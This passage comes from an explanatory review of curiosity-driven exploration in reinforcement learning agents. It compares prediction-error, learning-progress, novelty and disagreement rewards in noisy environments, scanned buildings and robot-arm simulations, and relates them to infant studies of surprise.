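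Elmoznino and colleagues also tested this in three small environments, including the code-breaking game Mastermind. In the noisy version, the game secretly picks one colour and replaces every peg of that colour with a random one before giving feedback. The feedback on guesses that use this colour is hard to predict and not very informative. Agents that sought error did almost as well as possible in the ordinary game, but worse than random guessing in the noisy one. They also did worse than random in the noisy versions of the other two environments, while agents rewarded for learning progress continued to do well in all three.

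### Unpredictable pushes in the 2018 room

The room that Haber and colleagues built has no screen, but some of its events are just as unlearnable. They call a prediction task *degenerate* if its inputs do not determine the right answer. In their example, an agent presses an object straight into the floor. The object does not move however hard the agent presses, so the world-model cannot recover the force from the images.

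The three-class scoring makes this case fairly mild, because the world-model only has to distinguish a downward press from almost no force, not a hard press from a gentle one. If those are the only two possibilities and the agent chooses forces at random, the best prediction is an 82% chance of a downward press, which gives an average loss of about 0.47 on that component. Averaged over the eight components of an action, this adds only 0.06 to the loss.

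But pressing down also increases friction, so sideways forces and twists may have no visible effect either. If the world-model had to guess all six numbers, its loss would be about 0.71, as calculated earlier, above the 0.28 threshold. The self-model could learn to predict that loss accurately, and the agent might then press objects into the floor again and again. Haber and colleagues do not report how often it did so.

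This problem would be hard to notice in the experiment, because objects are almost the only lasting source of high loss in the room. An agent stuck on pushes whose results it can't learn to predict would still search for objects, approach them and keep them in view, so its share of play could be as high as that of an agent learning from its pushes.

### Does a compressed code solve the problem?

The latent-prediction agent was designed partly to avoid degenerate tasks. When the agent presses an object into the floor, the force is impossible to recover, but the next image is easy to predict because the object will not move. A compressed code can also leave out details the agent cannot affect, such as flickering light.

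However, the agent's predictions can be uncertain for other reasons. If it turns towards a part of the room it has not seen recently, its latest images do not show whether an object will come into view. Haber and colleagues said it was "unclear whether this method fully resolved the issue" and suggested learning progress as one alternative. Their room had no separate source of noise that could draw the agent away from objects, so it was not a clear test.

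Burda and colleagues put a TV in a 3D maze and gave agents an action that changed the channel at random. The TV drastically slowed learning, even for agents with an inverse dynamics encoder, the kind the latent-prediction agent uses. With enough training, the agents sometimes learned to collect the maze's reward consistently.

The encoder fails here because it learns to keep whatever helps identify the agent's action, and a sudden change of picture is strong evidence that the agent changed the channel. It can therefore filter out leaves moving in a breeze but not noise that the agent causes.

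In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) used a simulated car in a valley and measured how many combinations of position and speed each agent reached. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. Agents that sought prediction error in an inverse dynamics code reached 90.9% of the combinations without this control but only 12.8% with it.

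### A choice between noise and something learnable

Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), including two of the 2018 researchers, Nick Haber and Daniel Yamins, tested the white-noise problem more directly in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*. They fixed a curious agent to the centre of a simulated room, where it could turn left or right by four different angles or stay still. Each quarter of the room contained one kind of moving sphere, or an interacting pair, and the agent could see only one quarter's spheres at a time.

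The spheres had no faces or markings, so the agent could tell them apart only by how they moved. Some stayed still, some went back and forth between two points, and some moved in random directions. Others behaved more like animals or people:

- In *reaching*, a sphere visited several objects in turn.
- In *chasing*, one sphere pursued another.
- In *peekaboo*, a sphere hid behind an object when the agent looked at it.
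- In *mimicry*, a sphere copied another's path after a delay.

Each of these four animate behaviours had a deterministic version and a partly random one, which gave eight settings. The agent's world-model had to predict where the spheres would go. A good agent should spend most of its time on the animate spheres. It should spend little time on the still and regular ones, which soon become easy to predict, or on the random ones, which it can never predict.

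### How γ-Progress works

A program can measure learning progress by keeping an old copy of the world-model and comparing its loss with the current model's on the same observations. If the current model has a lower loss, the agent has been learning about what it is looking at.

It is hard to choose how old the copy should be. In δ-Progress, the copy is the model from δ updates ago. A small δ makes the two models almost identical, so the reward is weak, but a large δ requires the program to store many copies of the network, and Kim and colleagues found that more than three took up too much memory.

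Their solution, γ-Progress, needs only one old model. After each update of the current model, the program moves the old model's weights slightly towards the new ones:

θ_old ← γ θ_old + (1 − γ) θ_new.

The reward is the old model's loss minus the current model's loss:

reward = L(θ_old) − L(θ_new).

Kim and colleagues set γ to 0.9995, so the old model moves 0.05% of the way towards the current one at each update. This makes the old model a weighted average of past models, which are on average about 2,000 updates old. The program makes ten updates every 40 time steps, so 2,000 updates take about 8,000 time steps. Any γ between 0.9995 and 0.9999 gave similar results.

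These invented losses, from partway through training, show how the two rewards differ:

| What the agent looks at | Old model's loss | Current model's loss | Error reward | γ-Progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still sphere | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Back-and-forth sphere | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Random sphere | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Chasing pair | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The error reward is highest for the random sphere, and the progress reward is highest for the chasing pair. Once the world-model has learned to predict the chase, its earlier and current versions will predict it equally well, so the progress reward will fall to zero.

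### What each agent looked at

Kim and colleagues compared γ-Progress with δ-Progress, prediction error and two other common intrinsic rewards.

*Ensemble disagreement* uses several world-models and rewards the agent when their predictions differ. In theory this avoids the white-noise problem, because with enough data all the models should predict the same average outcome for random events. *Random Network Distillation* (RND) instead rewards *novelty*. One network has fixed random weights, and a second network learns to copy its output. The copy is less accurate for unfamiliar inputs, so the agent gets a higher reward for seeing things it has rarely seen.

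The experiment used a mixed room, with one still, one back-and-forth, one random and one animate behaviour, and a noisy room, with three random spheres and one animate behaviour. Performance is the inverse of the world-model's final loss on the learnable behaviours, divided by the same figure for an agent that turns at random. A score below 1 is worse than turning at random.

| Reward | Performance, mixed room | Performance, noisy room | Settings with fixation on noise | Settings with no clear preference |
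|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ-Progress | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| δ-Progress | 2.20 | 2.46 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Novelty (RND) | 1.25 | 0.85 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Disagreement | 0.62 | 0.76 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Kim and colleagues counted an agent as fixated if its ratio of animate to random viewing in the noisy room was more than two standard deviations below that of the agent turning at random. By this measure, the error-seeking agent was fixated in every setting, and its world-model ended up worse than the random agent's. The γ-Progress agent usually turned to the animate spheres early in training, then gradually looked at them less as its predictions improved.

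Disagreement did almost as badly as prediction error because the models in the ensemble never converged on a common prediction for the random spheres. Novelty failed in half of the settings because random spheres move through the widest range of positions and keep producing unfamiliar views.

The size of γ-Progress's advantage is uncertain. The score of 13.79 has a standard error of 5.29, and the performance charts use only the best five of ten training runs, which could leave out failed runs. But the advantage is consistent, since γ-Progress gave the best final performance in all eight settings in the noisy room.

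The reason γ-Progress beat δ-Progress is less clear. Kim and colleagues set δ to 1, so they compared a lag of one update with an average lag of about 2,000. The longer lag may matter more than the averaging.

The study also leaves out much of what made the 2018 task difficult. The program gave the world-model the positions of all visible spheres and objects, so the model did not have to learn to see. The program also gave it information about which spheres influenced each other. Because the agent could only turn, the results show what it chose to look at but not whether the agent would have approached those things.

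The error-seeking agent also differed from the 2018 agent. It had no self-model, and it used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to learn the value of each turn from past rewards. The experiment therefore tests the choice of reward, not the whole 2018 design.

### Subtracting the error that will never go away

A program can estimate how much error will remain after training and reward only the error above that amount, instead of comparing an old model with a new one. *Curiosity-Critic*, by Bhaskara and Wang, does this with the critic described earlier.

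In one approach, an update should reduce the world-model's error on everything the agent has seen, not only on the latest event. Measuring this directly would mean testing the model on the agent's whole history after every step. But when the improvements on any one event are added together, the intermediate errors cancel, leaving only the first error minus the last. For example, if the error on an event falls from 0.8 to 0.5, then to 0.3 and finally to 0.2, the improvements are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. They total 0.6, which is 0.8 minus 0.2.

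The ideal reward for an event is therefore its current error minus its error at the end of training. The agent cannot know the second number in advance, so the critic estimates it. The critic trains on the error that remains after each update, and the reward becomes

reward = current error − critic's estimate.

For static, both numbers soon settle at the same high value, and the reward disappears.

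Bhaskara and Wang tested this in a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in the left half shows a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while cells in the right half show a new random pattern on every visit. The agent starts on the noisy side of the border and takes 35,000 steps. The table gives the world-model's final error on the learnable left half, averaged over five training runs, and the share of the last 5,000 steps that the agent spent there.

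| Reward | Final error | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Error minus the true noise level (for reference) | 1.74 | 95.3% |
| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Novelty of the grid position (RND) | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| Novelty of the pixel pattern (RND) | 6.84 | 1.3% |
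| Prediction error | 7.11 | About 0% |

The error-seeking agent again did far worse than random. It spent nearly all its time on the noisy side, and its world-model predicted the learnable cells no better than an untrained one.

One-step progress also did worse than random movement. A single update can reduce the error on a noisy pattern by chance, so the reward for a single step is unreliable. This fits the weak results for δ-Progress with a lag of one update. Progress seems to be a useful reward only when the program averages it over many updates or learns a stable estimate to compare against.

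Time spent in the learnable half does not fully explain the results. The agent that sought rarely visited cells spent more time there than the random agent, but its final error was more than twice the random agent's. This may be because the world-model trains only on the latest observation at each step. It may therefore forget old patterns, so the order of visits may matter as well as their number.

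Random movement also does well in this grid, because there are no walls and the learnable half begins next to the starting cell. Bhaskara and Wang expect it to do much worse in a maze. They have not yet tested *Curiosity-Critic* in a maze or with camera images.

### Tests in mazes and other noisy environments

Hou and colleagues tested a related method in a 3D maze that the agent sees through colour images. They also trained a second network to predict the world-model's error, but this network estimates the error before the latest update. The reward is this estimate minus the current error, so it measures progress without requiring an old copy of the world-model.

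The maze has three rooms and 2,176 positions the agent can visit. In one noisy version, a wall in the middle room shows random pixels. In another, the agent sees a random photograph whenever it chooses to do nothing. The progress-seeking agent visited an average of 1,434 positions with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the random photographs, more than any competitor in either case. Without noise, it visited about 1,269, almost the same as the best competitor. This is better evidence about navigation than the 2020 experiment, because the agent had to move around and learn from images. The advantage was modest, though, with the agent visiting 7.6% more positions than the runner-up across the three versions.

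Progress-seeking agents can also explore less than other curious agents when there is no noise. In the car test without noise, the progress-seeking agent covered 76.5% of the combinations, while an agent that sought ensemble disagreement covered 91.2%. With noise, the progress-seeking agent led by 67.0% to 61.0%, but its results varied so much over its five training runs that this lead is not convincing.

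Other researchers have had more success with disagreement. In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) tested several rewards in grid worlds where agents had to pass through rooms and use objects in the right order. When they added noise that the agent could trigger, agents that used RND or sought prediction error in an inverse dynamics code almost stopped completing the tasks. Two agents rewarded for disagreement between five models kept completing them. The better of the two used a new reward that gives less credit for probing the same gap in the world model again within one imagined sequence of steps.

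This seems to contradict the 2020 result, in which disagreement led to fixation in seven of eight settings. Kim and colleagues used three models instead of five, a different kind of world-model and a different kind of noise, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Disagreement keeps an agent from fixating on noise only if its models' predictions about the noise come to agree, which can depend on the models and on how much data they have.

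Noise does not always ruin the simpler rewards either. In a button puzzle that Joseph and colleagues also used, the RND agent still reached most of the configurations it reached without noise, and the agent rewarded for prediction error in an inverse dynamics code did only moderately worse.

An older method has the world-model estimate how random each outcome is and subtract that from its prediction error. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that in a grid world, a noisy TV triggered by the agent hardly affected this method but greatly reduced exploration by an agent that sought raw error. The method was less robust in the car test by Hou and colleagues, where its coverage fell from 33.0% to 13.2% when they added noise.

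Elmoznino and colleagues studied sequence models that learn from the examples in their input without changing their weights, so measuring progress would take much less computation. They proved that no reward calculated from a finite number of such a model's predictions can match the true information gain in every environment. They found good approximations for experiments in which each trial is independent of the last. A room with movable objects does not meet that condition, because every push changes where the next one starts.

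### The reward decides where the agent goes

In the room with moving spheres, the agents looked at different things even though they all had the same body and saw the same kinds of movement. Kim and colleagues analysed 371 training runs and found that the choice of reward strongly influenced how much an agent looked at animate spheres instead of random ones. The structure of its world-model made no significant difference. In the grid, the same RND reward led agents to different places depending on whether it measured the novelty of a position or of a picture.

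The 2018 agent's interest in objects therefore depends on which error it seeks, and that error might protect it from some kinds of noise. Suppose one wall of its room showed static. The main agent's world-model has to infer the agent's actions, so the static would increase its loss only by hiding evidence of those actions. If static filled the whole view and no object was within reach, the world-model would be uncertain only about driving and turning. Once it had adjusted its guesses, its average loss would be at most 2 × ln 3 / 8 ≈ 0.27, just below the threshold for high loss, so the agent would probably still prefer objects.

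The latent-prediction agent might not lose interest in a wall of random static, because it would have to predict the code for the next image of static. If its encoder kept any of the random detail, the agent could never fully predict that code and might keep looking at the wall indefinitely.

A progress-seeking agent should lose interest in the wall, but it might also spend less time with the objects. Unlike the 2018 agent, it would stay with an object only while its world-model was getting better at predicting the effects of pushing that object.

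## Does the result hold in larger and more realistic worlds?

The 2018 room had bare walls and at most two blue shapes. In their companion paper, Haber and colleagues called the work a proof of principle and wanted better graphics and physics, more varied objects and an agent with visible arms. By 2026, other researchers had put error-seeking agents into scanned buildings, a crafting game and simulated robot arms. Seeking prediction error still leads to movement that looks purposeful in a large building, provided that both the world-model and the agent have a memory of earlier camera views, but the habit of staying with an object transfers less easily.

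### An agent in 800 buildings

In *Remember to be Curious*, Goli, Kerr and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on prediction error alone in 800 scenes from HM3D, a collection of 3D scans of real buildings. The agent is a simulated drone with a spherical body and a forward-facing camera that has a 90-degree field of view. At each step it can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 15 degrees left or right, or pause.

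Each episode starts at a random place and lasts 1,024 steps. Training ran for 110 million steps, or about 107,000 episodes (134 per building), and took five and a half days on eight H100 graphics processors.

The drone cannot push anything, and nothing in the buildings moves by itself. The world-model therefore has no object physics to learn, and views of new places are almost its only source of prediction error.

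### A world-model that remembers the building

The world-model here is a 3D reconstruction that a program builds while the agent explores. The program uses 3D Gaussian Splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs that it can draw from any camera position. For each new image, the program adds one blob per pixel and uses a depth image to place it at the right distance. Every 16 steps, it also adjusts the blobs to better fit ten randomly chosen past images.

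The reward for a step comes from comparing a drawing with a photograph:

1. The agent acts, and the camera moves.
2. The program draws what the reconstruction contains from the new camera position.
3. It blurs and shrinks both the drawing and the real image, so that fine texture counts for little, and computes the average squared difference *e*.
4. If *e* is above a threshold, the agent gets a reward of 0.5. Otherwise it pays a penalty of 0.0002.
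5. The program adds the new image to the reconstruction.

(The paper describes the second value as a small penalty but prints it without a minus sign in the training details.)

As in the one-object experiment of 2018, the threshold means that a very surprising view gets no more reward than one that barely qualifies. The reward for one new view offsets the penalties for 2,500 familiar ones, more than twice the number of steps in an episode. The agent therefore loses almost no reward by crossing a familiar room, which it often has to do to reach a new one.

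The program gives the reconstruction the camera's position after each move, so the reconstruction never has to predict whether the drone will hit a wall. Its error depends almost entirely on whether the camera has already seen that part of the building. In a static scene, the reward is therefore close to a bonus for seeing new surfaces, and "prediction error" has a narrower meaning than it did in 2018.

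The agent's policy is a separate network, a *transformer*, which takes as input the sequence of images and actions from the episode so far. It uses the recent ones directly and keeps a running summary of the older ones. It receives no depth images or position data and has no access to the reconstruction, which Goli and colleagues discard after training.

This network also receives features from DINOv2, an existing vision network, so unlike the 2018 networks it does not learn to see from scratch. Another difference is that it has no self-model. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy using a second output, the *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come.

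Long stretches without reward make training difficult. Once the nearby rooms hold nothing new, the agent may have to backtrack for many steps before it gets any reward, and its behaviour can become fixed before it learns to do so. Goli and colleagues therefore replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones early in training, then phased these out between 25 and 30 million steps.

### Why forgetting creates false novelty

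In older curiosity methods, such as that of Pathak and colleagues, the world-model is a network that learns through many small updates throughout training. Seeing a kitchen early in an episode barely changes the network, so the same kitchen is almost as hard to predict a few minutes later. The agent can go back and collect the reward again without seeing anything new, which Goli and colleagues call false novelty.

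The reward a drone can collect by turning on the spot depends on whether its model retains what the camera has already seen. A full circle takes 24 turns, but the first image already covers a quarter of it, so only 18 turns bring anything new into view. If each new strip of wall is enough to pass the threshold, a drone with a reconstruction that keeps everything earns 18 × 0.5 = 9 in total, however long it spins. With a world-model that discarded each view as soon as it left the camera, every turn would be rewarded, and 1,024 turns would earn 512, which no route through the building could exceed.

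If the world-model keeps the last 64 images in memory, a full circle of 24 turns fits, so spinning no longer earns rewards. But a 100-step lap through two neighbouring rooms is too long to fit, so the drone could earn the same rewards again on every lap.

Goli and colleagues ran experiments much like these two cases. With the older learned world-model, the agent ended up spinning in place or stuck against walls and furniture, even when it had the new transformer policy. With a reconstruction made from only the last 64 images, the agent roamed only locally. The 64-image test is more informative because it mainly shortens the memory, whereas replacing the learned world-model changes several things at once, including the use of depth images and exact camera positions.

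The agent also needs its own memory. Even if the reward is reliable, a policy that receives only the current image cannot distinguish a room the agent has just searched from one it is entering for the first time. Policies limited to the last 1, 4 or 16 images covered less of the buildings than the full version, and so did a recurrent network of similar size. Giving a memory to the critic alone worked better than giving one to neither the critic nor the policy, even though the critic plays no role in choosing actions after training.

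One measure of these failures is the average distance from a point in the building to the nearest point the agent observed. It was 0.14 metres for the full agent and 1.10 metres for the worst of the weakened versions.

*An Exploration of Embodied Visual Exploration* compared four kinds of exploration method in 3D environments in 2020 and concluded that better memory architectures might be the key to scaling curiosity to visually rich spaces where an agent sees only a small part at a time. The 2026 results support this, but they also show that a better memory in the policy is not enough if the world-model behind the reward still forgets.

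### How much of a building does the agent see?

Goli and colleagues tested the agent in buildings it had not trained in. They used 100 buildings from the HM3D collection, with two starting points each, and 86, mostly offices, from the Gibson collection. They measured *completeness*, the percentage of points on the reachable surfaces that lie within 5 centimetres of something the camera has observed.

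They compared it with two earlier methods, Active Neural SLAM and Occupancy Anticipation. Both build a top-down map as they explore, choose places on it to visit, and leave the route to a separate planner. Each has one version that uses only colour images and another that uses a depth sensor. All of them trained for 110 million steps in the same buildings.

| Agent | Needs depth when exploring | HM3D, 256 steps | HM3D, 1,024 steps | Gibson, 256 steps | Gibson, 1,024 steps |
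|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious agent of 2026 | No | 56.5% | 74.9% | 67.0% | 82.4% |
| Occupancy Anticipation, depth | Yes | 52.7% | 74.6% | 63.1% | 81.2% |
| Active Neural SLAM, depth | Yes | 51.0% | 69.7% | 63.0% | 79.9% |
| Occupancy Anticipation, colour only | No | 47.7% | 68.9% | 57.3% | 77.9% |
| Active Neural SLAM, colour only | No | 45.3% | 65.4% | 55.4% | 73.1% |

The curious agent leads in every column, and by a wide margin over methods that also work from colour images. Against the best method with a depth sensor, it is nearly four points ahead after 256 steps, but in HM3D the lead shrinks to 0.3 points by the end. The paper gives no spread over repeated training runs, so it is safer to call the 0.3-point lead a tie. The curious agent uses less information, though, since the map-based methods also use readings of the camera's position.

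The comparison does not show how much the curiosity reward itself contributed, because the agents also differ in their networks and in how they choose a route. Training the same transformer on a reward for map coverage would isolate the effect of the reward, but Goli and colleagues do not report such a test. They also left out GLEAM, a newer map-based method, because it relies on panoramic images and a different set of actions.

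The curious agent's early lead may come from spending less time on each room. According to the *Remember to be Curious* project page, map-based agents often examine every corner of a room when they could be moving on to the next. The curious agent has less incentive to visit corners that add little to the blurred image.

Goli and colleagues also report that the agent seeks out doorways, follows corridors, returns to junctions and almost never pauses. This description is qualitative, and they do not count how often the agent went through a door it could have passed by, or how often it returned to a junction with an unexplored branch. In most buildings, a long route passes through doorways and junctions whatever guides the agent, so the completeness scores are better evidence of efficient exploration than the descriptions.

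### Using exploration to find things

An agent that explores well should have an advantage when a reward is hard to find. Goli and colleagues tested this by scattering apples through the buildings and rewarding the agent for each one it reached. They trained the curious agent on this reward for another 8 million steps. For comparison, they trained the same network from scratch on apples alone for 118 million steps, equal to the curious agent's total.

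The agent that had explored first collected a larger share of the apples than the agent trained from scratch. Its advantage grew when the training buildings contained fewer apples, and the other agent then searched only one room. Goli and colleagues describe the extra training as "a few" episodes, but 8 million steps is about 7,800 episodes of the usual length. Even so, the agent trained from scratch had almost 15 times as many steps with the apple reward.

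In a second task, the agent received a photograph and had to find the place it showed. It succeeded if it came within 1.5 metres of the right position with at least half of the target's surface points in view. The agent trained from scratch learned only to roam, while the curious agent found the target more reliably after its extra training.

The researchers also put the exploring agent, without further training, into two AI-generated worlds, one modelled on a hobbit village and the other on a spaceship. It went along corridors, found doors and collided with something only two or three times in 256 steps. Two worlds are too few to show how far the skill extends, but the agent evidently did not depend on the look of the scanned buildings.

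### Why this agent moves on from objects

When the drone comes across an armchair, for example, the first view earns 0.5 if it differs enough from the reconstruction. Flying around to the back may earn another 0.5, since the reconstruction has no blobs there yet. After that, every view of the chair matches the reconstruction, and the drone loses 0.0002 per step by staying. It has good reason to leave, since an unseen room next door offers up to 0.5 per step.

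Haber and colleagues' agent has no such reason, because its world-model still gets the pushes wrong however often it has seen its cone. The agent therefore gains by keeping the cone within reach.

Returning to the same thing for more prediction error was thus the main achievement in the 2018 room but the main failure in the scanned buildings. It is useful only when there is something left to learn. Another push gives the world-model a new example of how objects respond to force, while a second look at an unchanged kitchen adds nothing that a good memory would not already contain.

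The experiments in scanned buildings therefore support the general idea behind the 2018 experiment, that an agent rewarded for prediction error can learn to go where error is likely. They do not test whether such an agent approaches movable objects and keeps them in view. In the apple task, Goli and colleagues got the agent to go after objects by adding a reward for reaching them.

Letting the drone push furniture would not show whether the result holds in more realistic worlds, because the reconstruction cannot learn how things move. Each time the drone pushed a chair, the next drawing would show the chair in the wrong place, and a large enough change would earn the agent another reward of 0.5. The drone might then keep pushing furniture forever, even if the result were predictable. A television showing a film would cause a similar problem, though the blurring might turn fine random static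 into an even grey that the reconstruction could match.

Goli and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited to static scenes. They hope video models that predict the effects of actions will eventually replace the reconstruction, but current ones retain too little of what they have already generated. When they had one such model, LingBot-World, generate a full turn on the spot, the final scene differed from the first.

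Training also requires a depth image and the exact camera position at every step. A simulator supplies both directly, and the drone in these experiments always moves exactly as instructed unless it hits something. Training on a real robot would have to handle errors in both measurements. The finished policy needs only a camera, but Goli and colleagues report no tests on a physical robot.

### Which intrinsic reward builds the most useful world-model?

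The experiments in scanned buildings used only one kind of richer world and one version of prediction error as the reward. In November 2026, Keller and colleagues compared a much wider range of 24 intrinsic rewards, made up of nine curiosity methods, four entropy methods and eleven competency methods. They wanted to find out which rewards lead an agent to collect experience that is useful for tasks it has not yet been given.

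Earlier comparisons often used different learning algorithms for different rewards. Keller and colleagues built every reward into the same system, Dreamer, whose world-model has a recurrent memory. They also tried three ways of training the world-model to represent what it observes: reconstructing the current image, predicting the code of the next one, and keeping its internal state aligned with the code of the current one.

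The agents first explored for 1 million steps in simulated bodies and 5 million in Craftax, the gathering and crafting game. Task rewards did not influence their behaviour during this phase. A separate policy then learned each task inside the world-model, without practising in the real environment. Keller and colleagues divided the policy's score by the score of an agent trained directly on the task.

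The outcome depended heavily on the environment. In 25 tasks where agents controlled simulated bodies using joint readings, many of the rewards matched the agent trained on the task. In Craftax, which the agent sees as images, the best reached only the 51% mentioned earlier. Keller and colleagues attribute the gap to the structure of the game, where progress depends on long chains of steps, such as collecting the materials for a pickaxe before making one. Images alone do not explain the gap, because exploring from images worked well for a simulated walker.

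Plain prediction error, which did so well in Craftax, here means the error in predicting the world-model's own internal features, much like the error that the latent-prediction agent of 2018 sought. Keller and colleagues also tested how much each reward helped when the agent went on to practise a task, averaging over nine combinations of environment and world-model. The gains are relative to learning without prior exploration, as a percentage of the task-trained score:

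| Reward | Family | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RL (rarely visited states) | Entropy | 25.8% |
| Never Give Up (novelty at two timescales) | Curiosity | 23.8% |
| Random Network Distillation | Curiosity | 20.1% |
| Ensemble disagreement | Curiosity | 19.8% |
| Plain prediction error | Curiosity | 17.7% |
| Prediction error in an inverse dynamics code | Curiosity | 12.8% |

Plain error did better than the method of Pathak and colleagues, so learning a special code for curiosity did not help when the world-model already had good features. But in this comparison, an entropy method beat every curiosity method listed here, including plain error. The finding that curiosity is the strongest family comes from a different summary, which ranks the best four methods of each family across six settings.

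Never Give Up is also relevant to memory, because its reward multiplies two kinds of novelty, one relative to the current episode and one relative to everything the agent has ever seen. A place therefore loses its appeal as soon as the agent visits it in an episode, even if it is still fairly new overall. An agent that explored with this reward and then practised Craftax for 500,000 steps scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one that started from scratch. That second agent needed about 3.1 million steps to do as well. These figures leave out the 5 million steps of exploration, so exploring first would save steps overall only if the same world-model served several tasks.

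Keller and colleagues take the result as a sign that agents need better memory in complex worlds. The result fits the findings in the scanned buildings but is weaker evidence. In their version, the exploring policy learns from imagined sequences of 15 steps, and its memory of the episode goes back only to the start of each sequence, so it cannot record where the agent was 500 steps ago. Adding this short memory to Random Network Distillation, on which Never Give Up builds, raised the average gain by just 3.7 points.

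The closest Keller and colleagues came to object play was a simulated kitchen with a robot arm. After 1 million steps of exploration, the world-model from Random Network Distillation supported a policy that opened the microwave every time. None of the 24 rewards led to any success with a hinged cabinet, and only Proto-RL led to any with one of the stove's burners, with a success rate of 20%. Looking for surprises does not necessarily lead an agent to everything worth learning in a kitchen. These scores measure what the agent could do after exploring, and they do not report whether any reward made the arm return to objects or stay near them.

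### A robot arm and its objects

*Learning to See through Action* (Zarifis and colleagues, October 2026) does report how often a curious agent moves objects. The agent is a simulated robot arm with a human-like hand. Its basic reward is its vision network's error in reconstructing images, and the paper tests whether adding a recurrent world-model's error to that reward helps.

Training began with no objects in the scene, so that the arm could first learn how its own movements change the picture. This setup imposed the order of stages that the 2018 agent had followed on its own. After 10 million steps, each vision network was tested on 3,000 images of the arm in random positions.

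| How the arm collected its images | Reconstruction error compared with the vision reward alone |
|---|---|
| Random movement | 25.9% higher |
| World-model error alone | 3.7% lower |
| Vision error plus raw world-model error | 6.8% lower |
| Vision error plus adjusted world-model error | 14.5% lower |

With the adjusted reward, which is given only for unexpectedly large errors, training also reached the vision reward's final accuracy after about 4 million steps instead of 10 million. Zarifis and colleagues trained with three random seeds, and the results varied by 2% to 4% of the average error. The 14.5% improvement is well outside that range, but the 3.7% improvement from world-model error alone is not clearly outside it. The improvement was still 15.3% when they kept only 16,000 past images instead of 200,000, and 9.5% when they used a different arm.

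They then added objects and trained for another million steps. The arm with the world-model reward made 5.5 object movements of more than 5 centimetres per training cycle, compared with 4.6 for the arm with the vision reward alone, an increase of 18.2%. The largest movement of any object averaged 17.9 centimetres, compared with 12.2. The vision network also had 17% less error on the objects and 24% less on the robot, but only 5.6% less over the whole image.

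Starting this stage with a better vision network does not fully explain the arm's lower error. When Zarifis and colleagues gave the same starting network to an arm with only the vision reward, its final error was still 5.2% higher. In an example they plot, the world-model's error often rose while an object was moving, but the vision network's error did not follow the movement. The extra reward therefore seems to work partly by encouraging the arm to act on objects, as in the 2018 room.

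However, the pull towards objects is much weaker here. A cycle in the main experiment has 4,000 steps across ten parallel scenes. If cycles were the same length after the objects arrived, the arm displaced an object about once every 730 steps. The 2018 agent had an object in play in 61% of frames, but that only required the object to be within reach, which is far easier than moving it 5 centimetres. An arm with many joints can also cause errors in its world-model's predictions in other ways, such as by making large or unusual movements.

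Zarifis and colleagues do not say how often a randomly moving arm would have displaced the objects, so the increase is measured only against another curious agent. Because the camera is fixed, the agent could not learn to turn it towards an object or keep the object in view, whatever its reward.

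## Do infants and other animals explore in this way?

Infants seek out surprising things, as the curious agent does, but in one experiment they also looked away from events that were too surprising. This behavior fits a reward for learning progress better than a reward for raw prediction error. Researchers have only begun to compare curious agents directly with living subjects. In studies of zebrafish and fruit flies, neither of these rewards gave the best match.

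### Does the order of stages match infant development?

Haber and colleagues write that new abilities appeared in their agent at "developmental milestones" like those in human infants. The agent learned to predict its own movement, then played with single objects and, given a long enough horizon, gathered two. The researchers did not test this likeness against data from infants, leaving precise comparisons with children's development to future work.

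In their companion paper, Haber and colleagues acknowledge that the model ignores infants' severely limited mobility and motor control, which is a serious gap. The agent can drive and turn at full speed from the first time step, and it can push things without hands. Infants gain control of their bodies gradually, and crawling is usually their first way of getting around, according to *The role of locomotion in psychological development*. They can handle things within reach well before they can cross a room. The agent's order is closer to the reverse because it masters driving and turning before it plays with objects. The comparison holds better if "own movement" includes learning what one's arms do, but that makes the claim much looser.

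Infants could go through stages similar to the agent's for a different reason. The agent's stages come from how often it has each kind of experience and how hard that experience is to predict, because its body never changes as an infant's does. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* describes a study of 50 infants, observed at 11 and 13 months, in which walkers were more likely than crawlers to reach distant objects and to carry things. Infants might therefore progress from near objects to far ones because they become able to reach them, even if their interests stay the same.

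It is also unclear how often infants head for objects. *Changes in Posture and Interactive Behaviors as Infants Progress* discusses earlier research in which infants usually ended a bout of walking in the middle of the floor, not at a toy. The earlier researchers concluded that infants come across toys along the way instead of spotting one and going to it. This resembles the agent's accidental contacts early in training more than the approach it learned later. But in that paper's new data, infants directed more of their behaviour at targets as their locomotion developed.

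### Infants prefer moderate surprise

In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) measured when 7- and 8-month-olds lost interest in simple animations. In the first experiment, a screen rose repeatedly to show whether a toy was behind it. Each infant saw up to 42 sequences, in which the toy's probability of appearing ranged from 0 to 1. A sequence ended when the infant looked away for more than a second.

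A statistical model estimated the probability of each outcome from what the infant had seen so far. The researchers defined an event's complexity as the negative logarithm of that probability, which is the same kind of quantity as the 2018 world-model's cross-entropy loss. If the toy had appeared ten times in a row, another appearance had low complexity and an empty space had high complexity.

The infants were most likely to look away when complexity was very low or very high, and least likely at about 1.25 bits, which corresponds to an event with a probability of about 42%. The effect was small in this experiment, where each unit of squared distance from average complexity raised the rate of looking away by about 5%. In a second experiment, with three boxes, the increase was 31% or 43%, depending on the statistical model.

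A reward for prediction error and a reward for learning progress can both explain why infants tire of predictable events. Of the two, only the reward for learning progress explains why infants also turn away from very surprising events, since an infant who sought prediction error would keep watching them.

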